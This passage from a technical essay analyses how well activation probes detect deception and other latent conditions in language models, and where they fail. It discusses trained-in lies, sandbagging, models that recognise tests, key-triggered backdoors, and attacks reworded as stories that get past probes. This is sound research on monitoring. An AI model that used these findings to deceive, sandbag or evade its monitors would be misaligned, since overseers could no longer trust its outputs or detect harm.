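Label errors of this size are common. GPT-4o's labels for investigation and democracy disagreed with human labels in 8% of cases. If e and f were both 8%, a true base rate of 10% would be estimated as 2.4%. The real values of e and f may be lower, since keeping only pairs with opposite labels removes some mistakes.

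Human annotators also miss defects. In the coffee study, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 90%, but most conversations had no defect, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.61. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had overlooked, so the annotator who flagged 9 conversations found at most 9 of about 15 defects.

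A probe can also share its annotators' errors, which inflates its measured performance. Suppose annotators label only 80 of 100 lies as lies, because the other 20 can't be recognised from the text. A probe trained on these labels catches 72 of the 80 and none of the other 20. Its measured sensitivity is 72/80, or 0.90, but its true sensitivity is 72/100, or 0.72. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

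## Does a probe's accuracy hold on inputs unlike the labelled ones?

If the sensitive probe's specificity fell slightly, from 0.95 to 0.93, it would wrongly flag 7% of honest replies instead of 5%. If nobody noticed the change, a true base rate of 1%, as in the earlier example, would be estimated at 3.3%. If the specificity instead rose to 0.97, the estimate would be −1.3%. Halving only the sensitivity, from 0.90 to 0.45, would cause a smaller error, giving an estimate of 0.5%.

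The test for whether lies occur at all also fails. At a specificity of 0.93, the probe flags an average of 301 out of 4,300 replies from a model that never lies, far above the alarm level of about 240.

More unlabelled replies can't reveal the problem, because the old error rates and 3.3% lies would produce the same flag rate, 7.83%. Someone has to label honest replies from the new population. About 820 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.95 to 0.93 in the share of honest replies the probe leaves unflagged, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

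If the scores of honest replies follow a bell curve, an upward shift of only 0.17 standard deviations is enough to cause this. If the scores of lies shift by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the shift.

### What a probe may read instead of the concept

Training finds whatever separates the two labelled classes, which is rarely the concept alone. If a researcher collects lies by writing "give a false answer" in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, the lies will differ from the honest replies in their system prompt and perhaps also in length and tone. If the classes differ in topic or template, the probe can use that too. Such a feature is spurious if it correlates with the label in the labelled texts but not elsewhere.

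For example, suppose each activation has two independent numbers, both with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The first reflects lying itself and is 1 higher on average for lies. The second reflects the system prompt and is 3 higher on average for lies, because every lie in the labelled set came from a deceptive prompt. The best direction weights each number by its average difference between the classes, so w = (1, 3). It separates the classes by √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of 0.987. The AUROC is the same on held-out texts from the same source.

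The probe is now applied to lies that a model tells without any special prompt, where the second number has the same average in both classes and only adds noise. The separation falls to 1/3.16 = 0.32 and the AUROC to 0.59, although a probe that used only the first number would reach 0.76. If the second number is instead 3 lower for lies in the new texts, the AUROC falls to 0.04, which means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. Reversing its verdicts would help, but we would need labelled examples from the new source to know that.

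Real activations contain many more than two cues that a probe could use. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had four Qwen 2.5 models and two DeepSeek reasoning models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained logistic probes on the last token of each argument. The probes' accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for the larger Qwen models and above 90% for the larger reasoning model (7 billion parameters).

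To count the directions that carried the signal, the team trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until accuracy fell to chance, which took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B.

Boxo and colleagues meant this as a check that the probes had learned deception and not some correlated feature, but it can't establish that, because a hundred directions could all reflect deception or could reflect a mixture of deception, hedging, length and tone. The result does show that many different probes can score well on the same texts, though they may disagree on others. The team also cautions that asking a model for a wrong argument may not produce real deception.

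### Checking for spurious features

Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control tasks, which train a probe on random labels, were an early safeguard against memorising, but they don't catch spurious features. A probe that relies on the system prompt would look selective, meaning more accurate on the real labels than on the random ones, because the system prompt doesn't help predict random labels.

A text-only baseline is more informative here. If a classifier that uses only the words does nearly as well as the probe, as raw word vectors did for ambition, the probe's accuracy may come from wording.

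Researchers can also test probes on topics or templates that aren't in the training data. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three used the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would use deception in a different format.

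Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran several checks on deception probes in Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive replies. The first has factual questions that the model answers after being told to be honest or to lie. The second has deception in roleplay, and the third has replies that contradict a belief the model appears to hold. On the factual questions, logistic probes on the last token had AUROCs of at least 0.998 for all four models.

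The wording of the replies doesn't explain this, because a classifier that used only their words had an AUROC of about 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.48 for the largest. The system prompt, which isn't part of the reply, might explain it, because attention can carry information from the prompt to the reply's last token.

Results from the early layers support this suspicion. AUROCs were above 0.98 in the first fifth of the network, before the model had done much processing. In *Caught in the Act*, by contrast, probes on early layers were near chance, and accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing where to put the probe, but information about the system prompt can persist in later layers.

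The replies provide stronger evidence. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies contained the correct answer, even though the prompt instructed the model to lie. The probe scored these replies like the others. For the 27B model, its AUROC was 0.998 on deceptive replies with the correct answer and 1.000 on those without it. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, or perhaps an intention to deceive, but not whether the model went on to lie.

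This is a serious error for someone who wants to find false answers. The 27B model gave 384 correct answers to the 1,000 deceptive prompts. A probe that perfectly recognised the deceptive prompts would wrongly flag all 384 and none of the 1,000 honest replies, so its specificity for false answers would be only 1,000/1,384, or 72%.

The exact share of failed lies is uncertain because Kumar only checked whether each reply contained the reference answer. One reply correctly set the musical *South Pacific* in "World War II" but counted as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Such mistakes would not explain why the probe gave high scores to replies that did contain the reference answer.

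### From one kind of lie to another

Kumar also trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Roleplay | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Factual questions | Contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Roleplay | Factual questions | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
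| Roleplay | Contradicted beliefs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Factual questions | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Roleplay | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Several results are far below 0.5, as in the example where the spurious feature reversed. The roleplay probe transferred best, but its AUROC on contradicted beliefs ranged from 0.85 for the 4B model to 0.22 for the 27B model. Kumar argues that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow, but the evidence for a trend is weak. The four models' averages over the six results are 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, and only the largest model's average differs much from the others.

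The choice of layer doesn't seem to cause the transfer gap. If probes transferred poorly because the best layer for one kind of lie is a bad layer for another, retraining them at the best layer for the target dataset should help. When Kumar did this for the two larger models, the average AUROC instead fell slightly, by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model. However, the starting averages in this experiment were 0.711 and 0.602, while the table gives 0.58 and 0.42 for the same combinations. These averages should agree, so the size of the transfer gap is uncertain.

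The study was designed to choose between four hypotheses about how models encode deception:

- a single direction
- a subspace, meaning a small set of directions that together carry the signal
- a cone, in which moving one way along a direction means deception but moving the opposite way has no such meaning
- a by-product of entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token

Kumar rejects the single direction because of the poor transfer and because probes restricted to the top five principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, did better than probes restricted to the first. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with one component and above 0.90 for every model with five.

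The second reason doesn't support the conclusion. The direction of greatest variation isn't necessarily the one that best separates lies from honest replies. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the same data. The poor transfer is better evidence, but it shows only that these probes didn't find a shared direction. In the two-number example, lying changes the first number in the same way in every text, yet the trained probe fails on new texts because it relies mostly on the second number.

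Kumar judged the subspace hypothesis "weakly supported". Kumar compared the variation in the differences between deceptive and honest activations with the variation after randomly reversing the signs of those differences, and found no principal component above the random level in any dataset. The description suggests that the procedure reverses whole vectors. If so, it could hardly have found one, because principal components depend on products of a vector's entries, and these products stay the same when all the entries change sign. Kumar left the cone hypothesis undecided because there was no significant subspace to examine.

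The evidence against entropy is more convincing. The correlation between probe score and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and it was positive in some and negative in others. Removing the part of the activations related to entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

#### Is the shared signal missing, or does the probe overlook it?

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic probe on deception in roleplay, using Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on three other kinds of deception. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 for detecting a simulated trader concealing insider trading in a report, 0.874 for detecting the same concealment when the trader is asked to confirm what it did, and 0.606 for detecting sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

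Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to the top 100 principal components of the roleplay data and trained new probes on labelled examples of each target. These probes reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the information needed for detection was present in those components.

They then looked for components that would let a roleplay probe transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, while fitting the probe's weights only on roleplay. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC on held-out examples rose to 0.929 for the insider-trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. The original probe had failed because its weight was on other components. Keeping only the components it weighted most heavily worked no better for transfer than using them all.

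This search needs labels from the new setting, which people building a probe often don't have. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe what each component seemed to represent in the roleplay data and rate how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components had an AUROC of 0.881 on the reports, recovering 78% of the gap to the version that used target labels. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, recovering 25% of the gap. These results come from one model and one training dataset, and the useful components differed between targets. They show that different kinds of deception can share a signal, but they don't show that a single probe can detect every kind.

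#### Lies that training puts into a model

All of these lies come from prompts or scenarios. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared prompted lies with lies trained into models. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. For example, some assume the user is a woman and use feminine grammar when translating into French, but claim not to know the user's gender.

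The team used the kind of deception probe developed at Apollo Research and trained a new one for every model. The probes' median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the planted lies. Probe quality γ, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, therefore fell from 0.70 to 0.04. If the specificity stayed the same and an auditor corrected the flag rate with the old γ, the estimated base rate would be about one-seventeenth of the true one.

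Part of the loss came from the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary instructions and answers. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold. Resetting the threshold with labelled examples of the planted lies could therefore improve the balanced accuracy, but not restore it to 0.85.

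The training is at most part of the explanation. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the same behaviour about gender, the Apollo-style probe was again near chance, so it failed on this kind of lie even without the training. Another probe read the activations as the model answered "did you lie in the last message?". Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the prompted version, but its median was only 0.65 on the planted lies. For that probe, training the behaviour into the model seems to have made detection harder.

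*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of lies that language models were prompted or trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes performed near chance in many of its settings, as did detectors based on a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions.

More powerful detectors have a similar problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied, adjusting the models' own weights rather than only training a probe. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types. Training on one type of lie helped with others that were similar on the surface. For example, training on false denials of one ability helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, while training on factual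 lies didn't help with roleplay. The labels may partly explain the poor transfer, since a second check changed about a quarter of them. Researchers at Google DeepMind also argue that the field still lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

### How much does more varied training data help?

Varied training data helped most with changes of style. Kumar asked the Gemma models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a robot, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each. The average AUROC of probes trained only on plain replies fell from nearly 1 to 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for the 4B model, 0.61 for the 12B model and 0.49 for the 27B model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so lose more of the surface cues a probe relies on.

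Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data of the 4B and 27B models and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B. Sarcasm remained the hardest, at about 0.93 for both.

For the 27B model, the average AUROC on the same four styles rose from 0.485 to 0.983, mostly because the probe moved to another layer. The original probe was at layer 27. In the second experiment, Kumar selected the layer again and chose layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain replies already had an average AUROC of 0.921. The varied training data added the remaining 0.062.

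The change of layer also undercuts the claim that probes do worse on larger models. At layer 34, the plain probe for the 27B model did about as well as the one for the 4B model (0.921 and 0.916). Layer 34's large advantage didn't show on plain replies, because probes at both layers were almost perfect on them. A few examples in other styles would have revealed it, so varied data is valuable for choosing a probe as well as for training it.

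The styled prompts still contained the instruction to answer honestly or falsely. The improved probe may therefore detect that instruction in any style, and Kumar considers this more likely than the probe detecting a general signal of deception.

More varied training data has helped less across different kinds of lie. Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training sets for the Apollo-style probe, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. When Hopkins and colleagues combined several types of lie in training, detection improved only for those types, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Added data seems to help when it varies the feature that will vary in use, as the styles did, so a builder who doesn't know what will change can't count on it.

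### Long prompts and determined attackers

Ordinary use can change the kind of input a probe receives. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for cyber-attack requests on short prompts and a small number of conversations with several turns, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. In the harmful prompts, the attack request was only a small part of the text.

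Both simple pooling methods work poorly at this length, because averaging dilutes the attack almost completely and taking the highest score produces many false alarms. The last column gives γ for long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 0.85 |
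| Attention, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Attention, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.56 |
| Attention, best ten-token window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.96 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.97 |

An attention probe passes each token's activation through a small neural network, then learns how much weight each token should get. The selected design computes weighted averages within windows of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. A short attack can fill a window, so the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute it. A single stray token also has less influence than it would under a plain maximum.

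Training on long prompts worked slightly better still, but it took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations for such prompts don't fit in the processors' memory and the system has to keep moving data in and out. The better pooling method recovered nearly all of the performance lost on long prompts without those extra resources. Using the probe also took only slightly more computing resources, since the new designs are still tiny compared with the language model.

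The linear probe's failure on long prompts, where it might miss 99% of attacks, wasn't apparent from ordinary benchmarks. On 12 public classification datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source, logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.944, modestly below the attention probe's 0.975.

Other changes proved harder to handle:

| Kind of attack | Missed by the linear probe (average) | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
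|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Attack develops over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attack rewritten as a story | 48% | 42% | 21% |

Jailbreaks are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training, such as adding a strange string of characters to a request. The selected probe detected nearly all known jailbreaks, although none were in its training data. It did much worse on attacks spread over several turns. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were of this kind, so adding more might help.

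For the last row, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack in a narrative and kept only the prompts that led to a harmful response. The improved design hardly helped on these prompts, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to look for attacks, missed a fifth of them. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

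Overall, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, against 6.18% for the linear probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighting again counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found a design with an error of 2.53%, which differs from the selected probe's by well within the noise. AlphaEvolve's design missed 28% of the attacks rewritten as stories, fewer than the selected probe did, but it missed more of the known jailbreaks (11%). No design was best on every kind of input.

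A probe's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of inputs because its error rates differ so much between them. The linear probe detects 86% of short attacks and 1% of long ones. If 20% of attacks are long, its overall sensitivity is 69%. If attackers learn that long prompts work better and half of their attacks become long, overall sensitivity falls to 44%, even though the probe's sensitivity to each kind of attack is unchanged.

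If prompt lengths are known, the builder can estimate error rates and correct flag rates separately for short and long prompts. This requires a labelled sample for each group and only works if γ is large enough in both. On long prompts, the linear probe's γ is 0.004, so dividing by it would magnify every error in the flag rate 250 times. The builder would need to use a different probe for long prompts or label them directly.

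## Can a probe get round the limits of testing from outputs alone?

Prompt length is visible, so a developer who worries about long prompts can add some to the test set. A condition that exists only inside the model is harder to plan for. If it is rare in tests but common in use, the model can pass every test and still fail many of its users. A probe could in principle find such a condition in the activations. The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives how wrong a tester who sees only outputs can be, and how many inputs an evaluator with a probe needs.

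### A condition that rarely occurs in tests

In Srivastava's setup, an unsafe model gives exactly the same outputs as a safe one when the latent binary concept z is 0, and behaves differently when z is 1. The base rate of z = 1 is at most ε in tests and at least δ in use, where δ is larger than ε. The calculations below treat ε and δ as the exact base rates.

Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, which measures the harm it does. The average loss is ℓ₀ when z = 0 and ℓ₁ when z = 1, and L is the difference between them. The tester wants to know the deployment risk, which is the average loss in use:

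R = pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀,

where p is the base rate in use.

Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but is then driven every day in a snowy region, and a language model that is rarely tested on toxic language but has users who write little else. A more worrying case is a model that recognises tests. The forum post *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* points out that tests of a model's outputs are reassuring only if the model can't reliably tell tests from real use. If it can, z = 1 could mean "this is real use", with ε close to 0 and δ close to 1.

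Suppose the tester draws m random test inputs. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them has z = 1. The safe and the unsafe model then give identical outputs, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. Their risks differ by δL, so the errors for the two models add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is therefore at least

(δL/2)(1 − ε)^m.

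Srivastava's proof is less direct and gives half of this, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. When mε is at most 1/6, that is at least 5δL/24, or about 0.21δL.

For example, suppose the condition occurs in 0.1% of test inputs and 20% of inputs in use, and the unsafe model has a loss of 1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise. The deployment risk is then 0 for the safe model and 0.20 for the unsafe one. After 150 tests, there is still an 86% chance that the condition has not occurred, so the expected error is at least 0.043 by Srivastava's bound and 0.086 by the sharper one.

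The bound shrinks once the tester has probably seen the condition. At ε = 0.001, the first case with z = 1 turns up after 1,000 random tests on average. Srivastava calculates that the tester needs ln(20)/0.001, or about 2,996, queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, and about 4,606 for a 99% chance. These numbers assume that a single case is enough to reveal that the model is unsafe. If only one case in ten looks different from a safe output, a 95% chance of detection takes about 30,000 queries, and if none does, the tester can't detect the unsafe model with any number of queries.

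#### Finding the condition doesn't reveal how common it is in use

Testing from outputs alone is in one respect harder than the bound implies. The bound compares only two models, and the tester knows both of their risks in advance, so one case with z = 1 is enough to identify which model is under test. A real tester doesn't know δ. If 100 out of 100,000 tests fail, the condition might be just as rare in use, or it might affect half of all conversations, and more tests of the same kind can't show which.

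A tester who knows how the two populations differ can do much better. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how to estimate a model's average loss in several known environments from one set of test inputs. The tester weights each result by how much more common its input is in the target environment than in the test set. The number of inputs needed grows with the mismatch between the two, as measured by the chi-squared divergence.

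In the example, the condition is 200 times as common in use as in tests, so each test input with z = 1 gets a weight of 200 and the others a weight of 0.8. The chi-squared divergence is

(δ − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)) = 39.6,

and the weighted sample is worth 1 + 39.6 = 40.6 times fewer inputs than it contains. Three thousand test inputs are then worth about 74 inputs from real use. That is a poor exchange rate, but it does allow an estimate.

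To set the weights, the tester must know the base rate in use and recognise which test inputs have z = 1. This is possible for snow, because weather records give its base rate and anyone can see it. For a latent condition, the tester can do neither unless someone can read the condition from the model's internals.

### Can the tester do better by choosing the inputs?

So far the tester has drawn inputs at random. In practice, testers try whatever they suspect will cause trouble and adapt as they learn. To show that this may not help, Srivastava constructs a condition with no pattern at all. A random function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the condition holds wherever the number is below ε. However cleverly the tester chooses the next input, it has z = 1 with probability ε. The chance of finding the condition in m queries is therefore at most mε, and the expected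 error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This error depends on ε, not δ, so it is tiny, at most 0.00025 in the example. The random function scatters the condition evenly over all inputs, so on average the condition is as rare in use as in tests. Srivastava acknowledges this in the paper. However, in the abstract posted online with the preprint, Srivastava claims an error of δL/16, which is 0.0125 in the example, or 50 times that maximum. The paper doesn't prove this larger figure, and Srivastava has posted no new version since 19 February 2026.

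Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a condition that is common in use but that a tester who chooses the inputs cannot meet. The paper shows that, under standard assumptions, someone with a secret key could activate behaviour that no efficient tester without the key would find.

These are worst cases and, as Srivastava notes, they don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such conditions. Snow and toxic language, for example, aren't scattered at random, and a tester can think of them. But the worst case matters for some claims. Wu and colleagues prove that for abilities defined by a rule, such as adding any two numbers correctly, a model's errors can all fall in a small set of untested cases. A finite test of outputs can't in general rule this out, even for simple classes of model.

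*Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues that a model's good answers to a fixed set of queries can't guarantee that it will stay aligned after developers update it.

### The theorem for an evaluator with a probe

Srivastava then gives the evaluator a probe for z, with known sensitivity α₁ and specificity α₀, and a sample of inputs from real use. The evaluator uses the flag rate on that sample to calculate p̂, an estimate of the base rate, with the same correction as in the earlier calculations. The evaluator then estimates ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ from the losses of flagged and unflagged inputs. These three estimates give the deployment risk.

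The theorem states that the estimate is within ε_R of the true risk, with a probability of at least 1 − η, if the evaluator has at least

18/(γ²ε_R²) · log(12/η)

inputs from use and the same number from tests. Take a probe with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so that γ is 0.8. To get within 0.05 of the true risk with 95% probability (ε_R = η = 0.05), the evaluator needs 11,250 × 5.48, or about 61,700 inputs of each kind.

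The proof of this result has errors, and correcting them changes what the probe contributes. As stated, the result doesn't depend on ε, so 61,700 inputs would be enough whether the condition came up in tests one time in a thousand or one time in a billion. If that were right, a probe would remove the main obstacle to testing from outputs.

#### The corrected losses are wrong

A probe's mistakes mix the two classes, so the average loss of flagged inputs is not ℓ₁. Call this average A₁, and call the average loss of unflagged inputs A₀. Srivastava proposes the correction

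ℓ̃₁ = (α₀A₁ − (1 − α₀)A₀)/γ.

Suppose α₀ = α₁ = 0.9 and the condition has a base rate of 10%, with ℓ₁ = 1 and ℓ₀ = 0.

| | z = 1 (loss 1) | z = 0 (loss 0) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9% of inputs | 9% | A₁ = 0.500 |
| Not flagged | 1% | 81% | A₀ = 0.012 |

The formula gives (0.9 × 0.500 − 0.1 × 0.012)/0.8 = 0.56, although the true ℓ₁ is 1. The matching formula for ℓ₀ gives −0.05, a negative loss. Even with the right base rate of 10%, the estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.561 − 0.9 × 0.049 = 0.012 instead of 0.10. None of this error comes from sampling, so more data won't help. The estimate is off by 0.088, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.05, so the theorem is false for this estimator.

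The mistake is that A₁ and A₀ are averages within the flagged and the unflagged group, and the algebra needs averages over all inputs. Let J₁ be the average over all inputs of the loss if the probe flags the input and 0 if it doesn't, and let J₀ be the same for unflagged inputs. These joint means are J₁ = qA₁ and J₀ = (1 − q)A₀, where q is the flag rate. Written out by class, they are

J₁ = α₁pℓ₁ + (1 − α₀)(1 − p)ℓ₀,

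J₀ = (1 − α₁)pℓ₁ + α₀(1 − p)ℓ₀.

Multiplying the first line by α₀ and the second by 1 − α₀, then subtracting, removes ℓ₀ and leaves γpℓ₁. The repaired formulas are therefore

ℓ₁ = (α₀J₁ − (1 − α₀)J₀)/(γp),

ℓ₀ = (α₁J₀ − (1 − α₁)J₁)/(γ(1 − p)).

In the example, J₁ is 0.09 and J₀ is 0.01, which correctly gives ℓ₁ = (0.081 − 0.001)/0.08 = 1 and ℓ₀ = 0. Srivastava's proof seems to confirm the wrong formula because it switches from group averages to joint means halfway through and then drops a factor of p in the last step.

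The repaired formula still assumes that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the loss. If the probe catches the harmful cases and misses the harmless ones, the formula overestimates ℓ₁. For example, if the 9% it catches have a loss of 1 and the 1% it misses have a loss of 0, the true ℓ₁ is 0.90, but the formula gives 1.01.

#### With losses from real use, the probe cancels out

The repaired formulas lead to a surprise. The deployment risk is pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀, and if the losses come from the same inputs in use, this becomes

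[α₀J₁ − (1 − α₀)J₀ + α₁J₀ − (1 − α₁)J₁]/γ = [γJ₁ + γJ₀]/γ = J₁ + J₀.

But J₁ + J₀ is the average loss over all inputs. The probe's verdicts, its error rates and the estimated base rate cancel in the sum. An evaluator who can see the losses on inputs from real use can average them without a probe.

The plain average also requires far fewer inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value, and it implies that ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²) inputs are enough. For ε_R = η = 0.05, that is 738 inputs, while the theorem requires 61,700, or about 39,500 even for a perfect probe.

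Part of this gap comes from Srivastava's loose proof, which splits the permitted error into three equal parts and adds up worst cases. A tighter proof would give a smaller constant, but the probe would still be unnecessary. Srivastava also presents 1/(γ²ε_R²) as the exact rate at which the required number of inputs grows, but proves only that a number growing at this rate is enough. The plain average doesn't depend on γ, so that rate can't be necessary. A probe may still reduce the number of outputs that people have to judge, as distinct from the number of inputs needed.

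#### With losses from tests, the rare condition is rare again

The theorem also requires test inputs, which the proof uses to estimate the losses. In this version, the evaluator uses the probe to measure the condition's base rate in deployment, and uses tests to learn how harmful the condition is. This would be useful where someone can judge outputs in a laboratory but not in users' private conversations.

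Test inputs rarely have the condition. With ε = 0.001, about 62 of 61,700 do. The probe flags about 56 of these, along with some 6,160 others. The proof doesn't account for this, because it treats the averages for flagged and unflagged inputs as if each were computed from the whole sample.

A more extreme case shows that the theorem can't hold here, whatever formula the evaluator uses. If ε is one in a million, there is a 94% chance that none of the 61,700 test inputs has the condition. Suppose the evaluator knows that the base rate in use is exactly 20% and that other inputs cause no loss. The deployment risk is then 0.20 for a model that always does harm when the condition is present, and 0 for a model that never does. Both models give the same results on tests without the condition, and no estimate can be within 0.05 of both risks. For at least one of the models, the evaluator's estimate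 must therefore miss by more than 0.05 at least 47% of the time, which is well above the theorem's limit of 5%.

Even a perfect probe can recognise the condition but can't make it occur, so the evaluator needs as many test inputs as when testing from outputs alone. At ε = 0.001, they need about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the condition's effect at least once.

One case is rarely enough, and an imperfect probe increases the number needed. For the probe from the example, the repaired formula needs about 70,000 test inputs to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if the base rate in use is 20% and ordinary inputs never cause a loss. If 5% of ordinary inputs also cause a loss of 1, it needs about 500,000, because most flags are false at this base rate and the harm from ordinary inputs under those false flags obscures the harm from the condition.

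### What remains of the result

A probe helps when the evaluator can't see the condition or its harm in the outputs but knows what loss to assign to the condition. For example, a company may decide that every lie counts as a loss of 1 and every honest reply as 0, even though its reviewers can't recognise the lies. The deployment risk is then the base rate of lies, and the corrected flag rate estimates it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement of ln(2/η)/(2γ²ε_R²) inputs from use, or 1,153 in the example. A tester who sees only outputs couldn't estimate this risk with any number of inputs.

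| What the evaluator has | Inputs needed for ε_R = η = 0.05, with γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.001 | Does the probe help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from tests | No number is enough if the base rate in use is unknown | – |
| Outputs from use, with visible losses | 738 from use | No |
| Activations from use, with ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ known | 1,153 from use | Yes |
| Activations from use, with losses from tests | 1,153 from use, and 2,996 tests to see z = 1 even once | Yes, for the base rate |

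The only change from the first row to the second is access to inputs from real use, with no probe involved. Srivastava compares a tester who has neither a probe nor such inputs with an evaluator who has both, so part of the claimed gain from probing comes from this access.

Getting inputs from real use is often the hard part. There are none before a release, and if the feared behaviour is catastrophic, the developer can't wait to collect them afterwards. The developer can instead use a proxy, such as conversations with an earlier model. Srivastava calculates that this adds an error of at most τL if the average loss in each class stays the same, where τ is the total variation distance between the proxy and real use (the largest difference in probability for any event). A τ of 0.05 could then add as much error as is permitted in total, with or without a probe.

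The figure of 1,153 also assumes that the evaluator knows the probe's error rates in use. At a base rate of 10%, overestimating the specificity by 0.05 is enough to exceed the permitted error. Measuring the sensitivity requires labelled cases of the condition, which are still just as rare in tests. To collect 100 of them at ε = 0.001, the evaluator would have to search about 100,000 test inputs.

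Researchers can use prompts or training to deliberately produce the condition a probe is meant to detect, but the probe may detect the natural version less easily than the artificial one. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues found that probes that detected prompted lies were near chance on lies produced by training.

### What do internals add when everything else is equal?

A fairer comparison gives two evaluators the same inputs and outputs but lets only one look inside the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that does this in *Pando*. They also control for what an evaluator could learn by asking the model to explain itself, which Srivastava does not. If the model's explanation is honest, a tool that reads the internals may only repeat it.

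Zhong and colleagues first prove a general limit. Let Y be the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input X. The evaluator already has a record D of earlier inputs and answers and an explanation V, and may also get the readout W of some tool that examines the internals. Compare the best accuracy anyone could reach in predicting Y with and without W. The gain is at most

√(I/2),

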